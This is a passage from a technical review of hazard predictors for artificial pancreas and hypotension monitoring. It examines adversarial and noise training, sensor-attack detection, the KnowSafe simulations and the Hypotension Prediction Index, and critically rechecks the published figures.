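| Traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 |
| Births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 |

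Error on attacked input fell on all three datasets. On river flow, though, error on clean input fell more, so the gap between the two widened from 1.4 to 2.8. On births, the attack had hardly any effect even before this training. Much of the improvement may come from extra training, and the paper has no model that received the same extra training on clean data. Only the traffic result looks like a trade-off, with error falling about 5% on attacked input and rising about 6% on clean input.

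Anand and Pappas also built an attack that needs no access to the forecaster and only rescales the input to stay below the detector's threshold. It caused an error of 922 in the original births model, compared with 380 for PGD. A gradient search with badly chosen steps can therefore find errors far smaller than the worst case, and a model that withstands the search may still fail.

They also show that, for a linear version of the network, the bound on the damage from a disturbance grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead if the part that generates the forecast is unstable. In that case, a bad reading could distort a two-hour glucose forecast far more than a 30-minute one.

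### Random noise

*Gaussian noise training* skips the search and adds random errors from a bell-shaped distribution. For a linear model with weights $w$ and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error works out exactly as

$$E\left[\left(y - w^\top (x+\delta)\right)^2\right] = \left(y - w^\top x\right)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_j w_j^2$$

so adding noise amounts to a penalty on large weights. Suppose two successive readings are equally informative. Relying on one of them alone gives weights of 1 and 0 and a penalty of $\sigma^2$. Averaging them gives 0.5 and 0.5 and a penalty of $0.5\sigma^2$. The model learns to average, which is the right response to independent errors.

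Averaging does not correct drift. If a sensor reads 10 mg/dL too high all afternoon, the average of its readings is also 10 mg/dL too high. *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics* lists three main ways glucose sensors degrade: Gaussian noise, short spikes from interference or lost transmissions, and calibration drift. Training with Gaussian noise covers the first, and it rarely produces the worst case. In the two-input example, there are four ways to move both inputs by 0.3, and only one of them switches off the alarm. With twelve inputs, one combination of signs in 4,096 moves every input in the harmful direction.

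Training on disturbed inputs seems to reduce performance on clean data only slightly, if at all. *Classifying Automated Driving Systems Using Telematics Data* compared three kinds of network trained on vehicle motion data with and without added disturbances. On clean test data, adding disturbances changed the F1 score from 0.927 to 0.929 for one network and from 0.940 to 0.935 for another, and left the third at 0.918. None of these differences was statistically significant, but seven runs per model may well be too few to detect a small loss.

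### Worst groups and worst tails

An engineer can also leave the inputs alone and change which errors count. *Worst-group training* divides the data into groups, such as patients or sensor models, and minimises the average loss $L_g$ of whichever group $g$ does worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

*Worst-tail training* needs no groups. It minimises the average loss over the worst cases, for example the worst 20%.

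Suppose one model has a loss of 1 for nine patients and 11 for the tenth, while another has a loss of 2.5 for all ten. Ordinary training selects the first because its average loss is lower, at 2.0. Worst-group training selects the second because 2.5 is less than 11. Worst-tail training on the worst two patients also selects the second, because the first model's average loss on those two is 6.

Worst-group training suits differences that someone can name in advance, such as readings from the last days of a sensor's life. Worst-tail training can also pick up difficult cases that nobody has identified, but it will give extra weight to mislabelled traces too, because they also have a high loss. Both methods only reweight existing data, so neither can teach the model about sensor drift if no sensor in the data ever drifted.

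Training can combine the tail idea with disturbances by drawing many random changes for each input and allowing the model to fail on a small share of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this training kept clean accuracy within one percentage point of ordinary training on two image datasets and above it on a third, while worst-case training lost more clean accuracy.

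A broader version lets the adversary shift the whole distribution of the data by a limited distance. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) applied it to financial trading strategies. The strategy trained for larger shifts did worse than the ordinarily trained one when there was little or no disturbance, but much better when the disturbance was large. For a hazard predictor, the choice between the two kinds of training would depend on how often its sensors make large errors.

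### Changes that a real sensor could produce

FGSM treats every input as independent, which suits pixels better than glucose readings. It could change three readings of 100, 98 and 96 mg/dL to 109, 89 and 105. Glucose doesn't fall by 20 and rise by 16 within ten minutes, so a simple check would reject the sequence before it reached the predictor, and training on it would waste effort.

A realistic search has to keep each change within the body's limits, such as *KnowSafe*'s range of −5 to +3 mg/dL per five minutes. If the true level is falling by 3 per cycle, a false signal can rise by at most 3, so the error can grow by up to 6 per cycle. An attacker needs at least four cycles, or 20 minutes, to create an error of 24 mg/dL. The same reasoning applies to motion, since a vehicle moving at 1 m/s can't travel more than 0.1 m in a tenth of a second.

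Timing also limits how an attacker can change the readings. A predictor that uses 30 minutes of readings receives each reading in six successive windows, and a search that treats the windows separately may give the same reading six different values. The attacker also can't change a reading after the predictor has received it, or know which readings will come next. Derived inputs also have to match the data they're calculated from. The controller calculates insulin on board from past doses, so changing one without the other produces a state that can't occur.

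These limits describe disturbances that would pass a basic check. Real faults often fall outside them, as when a sensor drops out or someone rolls onto it in their sleep and the reading plunges. *GlucoFM* (2026), a large model for continuous glucose records, is trained with slow drift, short drops of this kind and missing readings as disturbances. These are closer to real sensor errors than Gaussian noise is, but they aren't chosen by searching for the worst case.

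### The 2022 tests of artificial pancreas monitors

The earliest work on disturbed inputs to artificial pancreas monitors tested the monitors on such inputs but did not train them on any. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) used the same two patient simulators and controllers as the 2021 paper, with 8,800 runs on each. Its monitors classify the controller's actions as safe or unsafe.

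They tested two neural networks. One was a plain feedforward network, and the other was an LSTM, a network with a memory for sequences, which took 30 minutes of data. They trained each of them with an ordinary loss and again with a loss that included expert rules:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{ordinary}} + w\,\left|y_t - r_t\right|$$

where $y_t$ is the network's output and $r_t$ is 1 if any rule marks the action as unsafe and 0 otherwise. The rules resemble those in the 2021 paper but have no learned thresholds. On clean data, the F1 scores were:

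| Monitor | Glucosym | UVA-Padova |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Feedforward network | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Feedforward network with rules in the loss | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LSTM with rules in the loss | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The rules improved the weaker network but made the stronger one worse. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rules didn't reduce accuracy. That is roughly true of the share of correct classifications, which fell by one percentage point for the LSTM on each simulator, but it isn't true of the LSTM's F1 score.

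They then added Gaussian noise of 0.1 to 1 standard deviation to the sensor data only, and FGSM changes with $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.2 to both the sensor data and the control commands. In one case, a barely visible FGSM change moved the output from "unsafe" with 93% confidence to "safe" with more than 99.9%. The FGSM formula limits only the size of each change, so the altered sequence may be physically impossible.

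With Gaussian noise on Glucosym, the ordinary LSTM lost 36.8% of its F1 score and the feedforward network lost 9.1%. The LSTM's memory may carry errors forward from one reading to the next. The feedforward network's score sometimes rose with more noise, because the noise set off extra alarms, some of which happened to coincide with hazards the network had been missing.

Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the *robustness error*:

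$$\text{robustness error} = \frac{\text{number of samples whose predicted class changes}}{\text{number of samples}}$$

If a disturbance changes the output at 100 of 1,000 moments, the robustness error is 10%. This measures consistency, not correctness. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a robustness error of zero, and noise that turns a missed hazard into a correct alarm counts as an error.

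Including the rules reduced the robustness error by up to 22.2% on average for Gaussian noise and up to 54.2% for FGSM. A 54.2% reduction would bring an error of 10% down to about 4.6%. This is probably because the rules mostly depend on whether glucose is above or below target and rising or falling, which small input changes rarely alter. Such changes could easily alter it when glucose is close to the target or nearly flat.

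The researchers also tested attacks by someone who can't see inside the monitor. They trained a substitute network on the monitor's inputs and outputs, calculated FGSM changes for the substitute, and applied them to the real monitor's inputs. The ordinary LSTM's robustness error stayed below 0.23, about half of what it was when the attacker had full access.

None of the monitors was trained on disturbed inputs. Zhou and colleagues mention perturbation training only as a common defence, and object that it takes a lot of resources and can't cover every method an attacker might use. So the 54.2% is evidence for expert rules, but the paper doesn't compare them with perturbation training.

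### Later work on physiological signals

Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, provide the comparison that the 2022 study lacks, though for diagnosing heart conditions from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Their attack used smooth changes that resemble real heartbeats, because sharp ones are easy to detect. Perturbation training raised the F1 score under attack from 0.532 to 0.712, while the score on clean recordings barely changed, from 0.796 to 0.795.

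This is the best case for the method because the model was trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on, so Jia and Liao call it an "oracle". Their own alternative, which steers the network towards the medically relevant parts of the heartbeat, reached 0.632 under attack. So did *randomised smoothing*, which adds noise to many copies of an input and combines the answers. A method that tries to clean the signal first lowered performance to 0.384. Jia and Liao also tested their alternative on recordings from a different source, where it scored 0.437 under attack, compared with 0.392 for the ordinary model, but they don't report this figure for perturbation training.

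Image classifiers often lose much more accuracy on clean data. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared image classifiers with and without perturbation training, and in the worst of its categories the robust models were on average 29.47 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but robust models were still substantially less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. It isn't clear why the models trained on heart recordings avoided this loss. Their $\epsilon$ may have been smaller relative to the differences between classes, in which case protecting against larger disturbances would reduce their accuracy more.

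In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) avoided this drawback by leaving the glucose forecasting model unchanged. They instead screened its input with a separate anomaly detector, trained on both genuine readings and readings altered by an attack within physiologically possible limits. Their data included readings from twelve people with type 1 diabetes and intensive-care records for two other tasks.

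Elnawawy and colleagues chose training patients in the opposite way to worst-group training, keeping only those whose predictions an attack affected least. They reasoned that irregular data makes genuine and altered readings harder to tell apart. Compared with training on everyone, this increased the share of altered readings that the detectors caught by 16.2% on average when the attacker had no access to the forecasting model and by 3.93% when the attacker did. Both averages cover all three tasks and apply to an attacker who doesn't know that the detector exists. Detectors also create a new problem, because the hazard predictor loses every genuine reading they reject.

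*ROAST* and *GlucoFM* both use disturbed glucose data in training, but neither trains a glucose forecaster on worst-case inputs and compares its errors on clean and disturbed readings. The ECG result is therefore the closest evidence for how much such training would reduce accuracy on clean readings.

There is better evidence on how noise affects ordinary glucose models. *Managing Exercise-Related Glycemic Events in Type 1 Diabetes* added up to 20% noise to the input readings of models that predict high or low glucose around exercise. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, fell by 0.216 for glucose of 250 mg/dL or more during exercise. It fell by less than 0.12 for each of the seven other events, a difference that an average over all eight would have hidden.

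Accuracy on clean data is also a poor guide to how well a model will handle disturbed inputs. *TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 forecasting models on inputs with structured faults. Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.544, and the third most accurate model was the least robust. Part of this could come from the robustness measure, which divides the extra error by the clean error and so penalises models with low clean error. Ranking the models by their error on the faulty data gave a different order, but clean accuracy didn't predict that order either.

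### *KnowSafe* with compromised sensors

The main results of *KnowSafe* assume trustworthy sensor data. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues let simulated attackers alter the readings and put a detector in front of the predictor. The detector adds up the differences between the actual reading $x_t$ and the expected one $\hat{x}_t$:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + |x_t - \hat{x}_t| - b\right)$$

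and raises an alert when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. The allowance $b$ keeps ordinary errors from accumulating. With an allowance of 2 mg/dL and a threshold of 10, a constant error of 5 adds 3 per cycle and triggers the alert in the fourth cycle, after about 20 minutes. A constant error of 2 or less never triggers it.

Attackers could act fast, to do as much damage as possible before detection, or slowly, to stay below the allowance. Zhou and colleagues report that the fast attacks lasted only a few cycles and that the slow ones changed the insulin doses too little to cause a hazard. After an alert, *KnowSafe* stopped using the sensor and reconstructed the patient's state from earlier, trusted data.

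| | Trustworthy sensor | Compromised sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards prevented | 92.8% | 88.7% |
| Runs with glucose above 180 mg/dL | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Runs with glucose below 70 mg/dL | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Furthest below 70 | 4.3 mg/dL | 6.3 mg/dL |

The overall success rate fell by 4.1 percentage points, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to reconstruction errors. The detector's delay also left less time for a correction. Low glucose became five times as common and accounted for more than two thirds of the additional failures, but the lowest value was about 64 mg/dL, which counts as only mildly low.

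The test measures how well detection and reconstruction protect the predictor. It doesn't show how the predictor performs on undetected false readings, and the table gives no separate rate of missed hazards. Zhou and colleagues cite the 2022 study as evidence that expert knowledge makes a model more robust to small disturbances. But that study used rules about unsafe doses, while *KnowSafe*'s forecasts use a penalty on implausible changes in glucose. False readings that drift slowly enough are plausible at every step, so the penalty doesn't train the network to discount them.

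## Tests in simulated artificial pancreas systems

The group that built the fault-injection grid also ran the main tests of predictors trained on it. Only one of its experiments, first run in 2021 and later repeated, compares training with and without faulty runs. *KnowSafe*, whose final version Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, reports better results, but every learned model in its simulations was trained on hazardous data. Its tests show how well a complete system can forecast and prevent hazards in simulation, but not how much the hazardous data contributed.

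### Thresholds learned with and without faulty runs

The 2021 monitor compares each dose with a set of expert rules, and only the thresholds in those rules come from data. Zhou and colleagues first learned the thresholds from runs without faults. With those thresholds, the monitor gave an early warning in 88.3% of cases and missed 9% of the hazardous runs. Adding faulty runs to the training data improved early detection by 11.3% and the F1 score by 8.5%. Early warnings therefore rose to 99.6% if the 11.3% is in percentage points, or to 98.3% if it is a relative improvement.

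Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison and gave more detail in *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their result for faulty runs matches their result for the Glucosym simulator, so the table also includes the Glucosym result for the same rules with default thresholds.

| Thresholds | False positive rate | False negative rate | F1 |
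|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Learned from fault-free runs | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Learned from faulty runs | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

A monitor that learned from fault-free runs did hardly better than one that didn't learn at all. Learning from faulty runs removed almost all the misses, and the false positive rate stayed the same to two decimal places, so the monitor didn't catch more hazards simply by raising many more alarms. This is the most direct evidence in these studies for training on faulty data.

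The miss rate with fault-free thresholds is three times as high here as in 2021, probably because the two papers count differently. Zhou and colleagues describe the 27% as a share of simulations, but they also report 96% accuracy for the same test. With these error rates, accuracy can be that high only if at most about 15% of the cases are hazardous. About a third of the simulations were hazardous, so the paper probably counts single moments instead of whole simulations. That would raise the miss rate, because a monitor that reacts late to an overdose misses several moments even though it detects the hazard during the simulation.

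Thresholds learned from fault-free data could cause such delays. Suppose that without faults, a patient's glucose drops too low only when the controller adds insulin with at least 3 units already on board. The learned threshold is then just under 3 units. A fault that keeps adding insulin for an hour can cause the same drop starting from 2 units, but the monitor raises the alarm only when the insulin on board gets close to 3, after the overdose has begun. In the 2024 test, 4.9% of the hazards that the fault-free version detected had already begun when the alarm came, compared with 0.8% for the version trained on faulty runs.

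On the UVA-Padova simulator, the default thresholds missed only 4% of hazards, which left less room for improvement. Learning from faulty runs raised F1 from 0.89 to 0.97. The group also tested a driving simulator, where the default thresholds had a false positive rate of 0.29 and learning raised F1 from 0.66 to 0.97. Neither comparison includes thresholds learned from fault-free runs.

### What differed between the two training sets

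The experiment compares runs with and without faults, which isn't the same as comparing hazardous and normal runs. The learning method uses only hazardous traces, so the fault-free set must have included some hazardous traces. That is plausible, because some simulated patients developed hazards without any fault.

The sets probably also differed greatly in size. In a simulator without noise, a fault-free run depends only on the patient and the starting glucose, so seven starting values, as in *KnowSafe*, can produce only seven different fault-free runs per patient, compared with 882 faulty ones. The improvement could come from having more hazardous traces, from the unusual doses in them, or both. A fairer test would give both versions the same number of hazardous traces.

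It is also unclear how far the result applies to neural networks. The expert rules already include the direction of insulin's effect, so bad data can only misplace a threshold. A neural forecaster has to learn the direction as well, and it can learn the wrong one from fault-free data. It would probably gain more from faulty runs than the rules did, but none of these papers compares the same forecaster trained with and without them. *KnowSafe* trains a forecaster on real patient records, which contain no injected faults, but tests only how accurately it predicts glucose.

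### Classifiers tested on runs without faults

Training on faulty runs can also make classifiers perform worse on fault-free ones. In the 2021 paper, Zhou and colleagues tested the neural-network and decision-tree classifiers they had trained on faulty runs on fault-free runs. The classifiers lost at least 48.9% of their F1 score, while the rule-based monitor lost 3.9%.

Part of this loss may come from hazards being rarer in fault-free runs, which lowers F1 even if the error rates stay the same. If $p$ is the share of hazardous cases, $m$ the false negative rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

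$$F_1 = \frac{2p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + p + f(1-p)}$$

In the 2024 paper, the LSTM classifier missed 6% of the hazardous moments on Glucosym and had a false positive rate of 4%. The rule-based monitor's rates were 2% and 1%. If these rates stay fixed and only the share of hazardous moments changes, the scores are:

| Hazardous moments | F1, LSTM | F1, rule-based monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
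| 5% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1.5% | 0.41 | 0.74 |

A fall from 10% to 1.5% would halve the LSTM's score without the LSTM making any more errors. But the same fall would lower the monitor's score by about 22%, and that score dropped only 3.9%. The smaller drop is consistent with a fall to about 5%, which would lower the LSTM's score by only about 15%.

So rarer hazards probably don't explain the whole drop, and the classifiers probably did get worse. But the monitor may instead have got better on fault-free runs, because a working controller gives fewer of the doses that the rules prohibit. Reporting the two error rates separately would have shown which happened.

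The classifiers may do worse because of their training data. Every run contained a fault, and about a third of the runs on Glucosym became hazardous. The labels also marked correct doses as unsafe if a hazard followed later in the run. The classifiers could therefore have learned to treat ordinary readings as signs of moderate risk, which is too pessimistic for a night without faults. Adding fault-free runs to the training set should reduce this problem, since most ordinary readings would then have normal outcomes.

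### The forecasts in *KnowSafe*

Zhou and colleagues compared each of *KnowSafe*'s 30-minute and two-hour forecasters with an LSTM of the same design trained without the penalty on implausible changes. The error in the table is the root mean square error in mg/dL, and the last column gives the error in the predicted time of the hazard, converted from control cycles to minutes.

| Simulator and model | Error | False negative rate | False positive rate | Time error (min) |
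|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucosym, 30 min, plain | 0.61 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.9 |
| Glucosym, 30 min, *KnowSafe* | 0.38 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.7 |
| Glucosym, 2 h, plain | 2.34 | 3.7% | 9.1% | 4.5 |
| Glucosym, 2 h, *KnowSafe* | 1.46 | 1.4% | 6.1% | 3.2 |
| UVA-Padova, 30 min, plain | 3.14 | 4.5% | 8.2% | 1.1 |
| UVA-Padova, 30 min, *KnowSafe* | 2.85 | 0% | 1.2% | 1.0 |
| UVA-Padova, 2 h, plain | 7.66 | 21.3% | 9.1% | 11.2 |
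| UVA-Padova, 2 h, *KnowSafe* | 7.20 | 1.5% | 3.9% | 10.4 |

The 30-minute forecast in *KnowSafe* had no false negatives, but the two-hour forecast missed 1.4% of the hazardous runs on Glucosym and 1.5% on UVA-Padova, or about 95 runs in total. Zhou and colleagues' claim of no false negatives in the abstract is therefore true only of the 30-minute forecast. The system raises an alarm if either forecast predicts a hazard, so it still catches the runs that the two-hour forecast missed, but at most 30 minutes before the hazard.

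Zero misses is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because the test scores whole runs. A model misses a run only if it forecasts safe glucose at every cycle, including those just before glucose leaves the safe range and those after. The runs that the two-hour forecast missed are therefore probably ones in which glucose barely left that range. The test would be more demanding if it required the alarm to come, for example, at least an hour before the hazard.

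Both models trained on the same mixture of data, so the comparison with the plain LSTM measures the benefit of the penalty. The largest reported improvement is in the two-hour forecast on UVA-Padova, where the miss rate fell from 21.3% to 1.5% although the average error fell by only 6%. The 21.3% is doubtful because it conflicts with the plain LSTM's F1 score. A model that catches a share $R$ of the hazards can have an F1 of at most $2R/(1+R)$, which is 0.88 for $R = 0.787$, but the paper reports 0.899. The printed F1 and false positive rate imply a miss rate of about 6%, in which case the penalty would still have helped, but by much less.

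### Hazards prevented in simulation

When *KnowSafe* predicts a hazard, it generates a series of glucose values that lead back to the target range, and a second neural network calculates the doses for that path. To test the whole system, Zhou and colleagues reran all 6,545 hazardous simulations with it and with several alternatives.

| System | Hazards prevented |
|---|---|
| *KnowSafe* | 92.8% |
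| *KnowSafe*'s forecasts, doses from one network without a planned path | 88.5% |
| One network that replaces the controller's dose when the two disagree | 85.4% |
| Data only: same design as *KnowSafe*, without expert knowledge | 52.7% |
| Expert rules only | 50.9% |
| Physical model that looks one step ahead | 21.1% |

The remaining failures with *KnowSafe* were mild. Glucose stayed between 65.7 and 201.6 mg/dL in all the reruns, compared with a range of 20.4 to 355.3 mg/dL without correction.

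Missed hazards explain little of the 40-point difference between *KnowSafe* and the data-only version. The data-only version's short forecasts missed 0.8% of the hazardous runs on one simulator and 4.5% on the other, and its warnings came about as early as *KnowSafe*'s, yet 47.3% of its corrections failed. Most of its failures must therefore have happened after the alarm.

The path planner is one likely cause. A patient's glucose can't follow a path that turns too sharply, whatever doses the pump gives. Without the expert limits on how fast glucose and insulin may change, the planner produced a path that respected those limits in 3% to 32% of runs, depending on the simulator and the forecast. With the limits, it did so in 86% to 95% of runs.

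The 2021 monitor had the same weakness. It detected nearly all hazards, but its corrections prevented only 54% of them. In the 2024 paper, it gave about 100 minutes' warning on average, longer than the 60 to 90 minutes that insulin takes to reach its peak effect. The correction in 2021 was either a fixed dose of insulin or none, which seems to have been a greater limitation than the prediction.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the systems on the 11,095 simulations that had a fault but no hazard. *KnowSafe* raised a false alarm in 5.4% of them, and none of its needless corrections caused a hazard. Nearly all of these alarms must have come from the two-hour forecast, because the shorter forecast has a false positive rate of only 0.3% to 1.2%. The single network that prevented 85.4% of hazards did so by intervening almost all the time. It intervened needlessly in 96.9% of these runs and caused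 new hazards in 21.3%.

### How similar the test runs were to the training runs

For each patient, Zhou and colleagues split the runs into four equal parts and tested the models on each part after training them on the other three. This is a standard method, but the runs come from a grid, and many are nearly the same.

Each run has one of 3 start times, 3 durations, 7 starting glucose values and 14 fault values, so each test run differs in only one setting from 2 + 2 + 6 + 13 = 23 other runs for the same patient. With a random split, about 17 of those 23 are in the training set. On a simulator without noise, runs with the same starting glucose are also identical until the fault begins. The low errors on Glucosym therefore partly reflect how well the models interpolate between training runs.

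A stricter test would leave a whole type of fault out of training. An engineer could train a predictor on all the runs except those in which a fault sets the insulin rate to its maximum, and then test it on those. Neither central study reports such a test. In *KnowSafe*, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that learned models often do worse in unfamiliar situations, and respond by including the most commonly reported faults in training. That makes unfamiliar faults less frequent but doesn't measure how well the model performs when one occurs.

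The closest test to a new kind of fault uses an attacker who knows how the system works and stops the attack before it would set off the alarm. The fault values are the same as in training, but the attacks can end at times the grid doesn't include. *KnowSafe* kept glucose in the safe range in every run, while the data-only version let it leave the range in 2,958 runs and the physical model in 5,026. This is encouraging because an attacker in the simulation could not cause a hazard without being noticed. But a familiar fault that stops early is much easier to handle than a new kind of fault.

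The 92.8% success rate in preventing hazards may also include tests on training data. All 6,545 hazardous runs were rerun, and the paper doesn't say which of the four trained versions handled each one. If each run went to the version that had not trained on it, the test used no training data. If every version handled every run, three quarters of the reruns involved training data, and the 92.8% could be an average of 95% on familiar runs and 86% on new ones. The real difference may be smaller, because a rerun departs from the recorded run as soon as the correction starts, which makes what the model learned about the original outcome less useful.

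### New patients and real readings

*KnowSafe* needs a separate model for each patient, and new training when the patient's body or the equipment changes. The 2024 paper gives some idea of how well a monitor works without patient-specific training. Zhou and colleagues learned the monitor's thresholds from the faulty runs of 70% of the simulated patients and tested them on the other 30%. The false negative rate was 8%, compared with less than 0.5% for thresholds fitted to each patient. The false positive rate was 8% instead of 1%, and F1 was 0.89 instead of 0.96. These results are still better than those for fault-free thresholds in the earlier comparison, so faulty data from other patients seems to be useful, though less so than the patient's own.

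Researchers can't collect faulty runs from real patients, so they have to simulate them. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel et al., 2022) describes adjusting a simulator's parameters until it reproduces a patient's recorded glucose. An engineer could then inject faults into that simulation. However, the parameters would come from ordinary records, which may contain little information about what a large insulin dose does at low glucose. The simulator could therefore fit the records well but predict the effects of an overdose incorrectly.

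*KnowSafe*'s forecasts have also been much less accurate on real data than on Glucosym. The error was 6.35 mg/dL on records from a clinical trial with 45 participants and 7.69 on the OpenAPS Data Commons. On Glucosym, it was 0.38 for the short forecast and 1.46 for the long one. The errors on UVA-Padova, which adds sensor noise, were 2.85 and 7.20, closer to those on real data. On the trial data, *KnowSafe*'s error was slightly lower than an earlier model's, which was 7.19.

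Errors of this size can cause a predictor to miss a drop just below the 70 mg/dL limit. Suppose glucose will drop to 66 mg/dL, and the forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 7.69, the forecast is above 70 about 30% of the time. With 2.85 this happens about 8% of the time, and with 0.38 practically never. A predictor can catch the same drop in any of several forecasts, so the share of missed hazards would be lower than 30%, but zero seems unlikely.

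Zhou and colleagues did not test hazard prediction on the real records because hazards are rare in them, but glucose outside the safe range is common. In the six-month clinical trial they used to check the testbed, the 168 patients were in the safe range only 66.18% of the time. Few of these episodes are likely to come from a faulty controller, but testing on them would still show whether the low miss rates hold with real sensors and patients. The simulated nights are also less eventful than ordinary life, with OpenAPS keeping glucose in the safe range 93.49% of the time and Basal-Bolus 79.46%.

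### How many alarms would be correct

More than a third of the runs in *KnowSafe*'s tests were hazardous. In actual use, the share would depend on the patient and the definition of a hazard, and it would presumably be much lower for hazards caused by controller faults. If hazards were rarer, a smaller share of alarms would be correct, even if the error rates stayed the same.

Take the two-hour forecast on Glucosym, with 1.4% misses and 6.1% false alarms. In 1,000 runs of which 366 are hazardous, it gives about 361 correct alarms and 39 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs are hazardous, it gives about 10 correct alarms and 60 false ones, and only 14% are correct. The same calculation for all four forecasts gives:

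| Forecast | Correct alarms at the test's hazard share | At 10% hazardous | At 1% hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucosym, 30 min | 99% | 97% | 77% |
| Glucosym, 2 h | 90% | 64% | 14% |
| UVA-Padova, 30 min | 98% | 90% | 46% |
| UVA-Padova, 2 h | 94% | 74% | 20% |

For a patient who uses the system every night and has a hazard on 1% of nights, the two-hour forecast on Glucosym would give about 22 false alarms a year and three or four correct ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the alarm does. If it wakes the patient, many people would probably switch it off. If it only makes the pump adjust the next few doses slightly, the false alarms may do no harm, since none of the needless corrections in the simulations caused a hazard. It would make sense to use the two-hour forecast for gentle corrections and the 30-minute forecast to wake the patient.

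The calculation assumes that the false positive rate is the same on ordinary nights, but it could be higher or lower. Every normal run in the test contained a fault, and in some of them glucose must have come close to the limit. That should happen less often on ordinary nights, so there should be fewer false alarms of this kind. But the classifiers in the 2021 paper probably did worse on fault-free runs, and *KnowSafe*'s forecasters were trained on the same sort of data. A test on fault-free runs would take little effort, and it is surprising that the paper doesn't include one.

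It may also be possible to filter out some false alarms. In the 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues trained another network to estimate the time left before the hazard, and ignored alarms when the estimate was too long, for example longer than the average time from fault to hazard. This reduced the monitor's false positive rate by 61.8% on Glucosym and 44.3% on UVA-Padova. If the filter reduced the false positive rate of *KnowSafe*'s two-hour forecast by 61.8% without removing any correct alarms, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 14% to about 30% when 1% of runs are hazardous. Removing no correct alarms is a strong assumption, because the time estimate was off by 45 minutes on average and the filter removes the earliest alarms.

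### Evidence from other groups

All these results come from one group and its own testbed. No other group appears to have repeated *KnowSafe*'s tests or the comparison of faulty with fault-free training data. Repeating them would not be hard, since the testbed and the simulated runs are public.

Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues, in *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor*, consider it a key challenge to tell an attack from a large unknown disturbance, in their case a meal. The simulated nights in these tests include no meals, so they don't test whether a predictor can make this distinction, and its false positive rate would probably be higher in daytime use.

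In *Real-time Detection of Infusion Site Failures in a Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, Howsmon, Baysal and colleagues tested a detector of infusion site failures in patients. The grid doesn't include this fault. When a site fails, the pump reports a normal dose but the insulin doesn't reach the body properly. *KnowSafe* assumes that the patient receives what the pump delivers, so its input would have the wrong dose. The detector tested in patients caught 11 of 15 failures (73.3%) and gave 0.27 false alarms a day in one arm of the study. With so few failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. *KnowSafe* gave false alarms in 5.4% of the 12.5-hour runs, or about 0.1 a day if each of those runs had one alarm. The two systems detect different things, so their figures can't show which is better, but the results in patients are a more realistic guide than the simulations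 to what a first clinical test might find.

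## Hazard predictors trained on patient records

Patient records avoid the main weakness of the simulations because the hazards in them really happened. But researchers still have to choose which parts of a record to use as hazardous and normal examples, and a bad choice can make a predictor look much better than it is. Doctors and patients also respond to signs of danger, so a record often doesn't show what would have happened if they hadn't.

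Both problems affect the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial program from Edwards Lifesciences that warns doctors of low blood pressure (*hypotension*) during surgery. It analyses the pressure wave from a sensor in an artery and outputs a number from 0 to 100. The review *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* gives 85 as the threshold for starting treatment.

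### How Hatib and colleagues chose their examples

Hatib and colleagues (2018) trained the index on the records of 1,334 patients, with 25,461 episodes of hypotension, and tested it on another 204 patients. They defined hypotension as a *mean arterial pressure*, the average over the heartbeat, below 65 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) for at least a minute. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, quote the rules for choosing examples:

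- For a hazardous example, Hatib and colleagues found an episode of hypotension and took the reading from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before it.
- For a normal example, they found 30 minutes in which every reading was above 75 mmHg, at least 20 minutes away from any hypotension, and took the reading in the middle.

They considered more than 2.6 million features of the pressure wave, most of them combinations of simpler ones, and kept 23. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, produces the index. The exact formula is a trade secret.

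In the reported results, the index identified 88% of the hazardous examples fifteen minutes ahead, with a false positive rate of 13%. Five minutes ahead, it identified 92%, with a false positive rate of 8%.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen became suspicious because of the ROC curve, which plots the share of hazards caught against the false positive rate at every alarm threshold. At one threshold, the index predicted more than 60% of hypotension five minutes ahead with practically no false alarms. That would be remarkable in an operating theatre. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, an editorial on their article, points out that blood loss, the surgeon's movements and the anaesthetic can all lower blood pressure.

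### The missing pressures between 65 and 75

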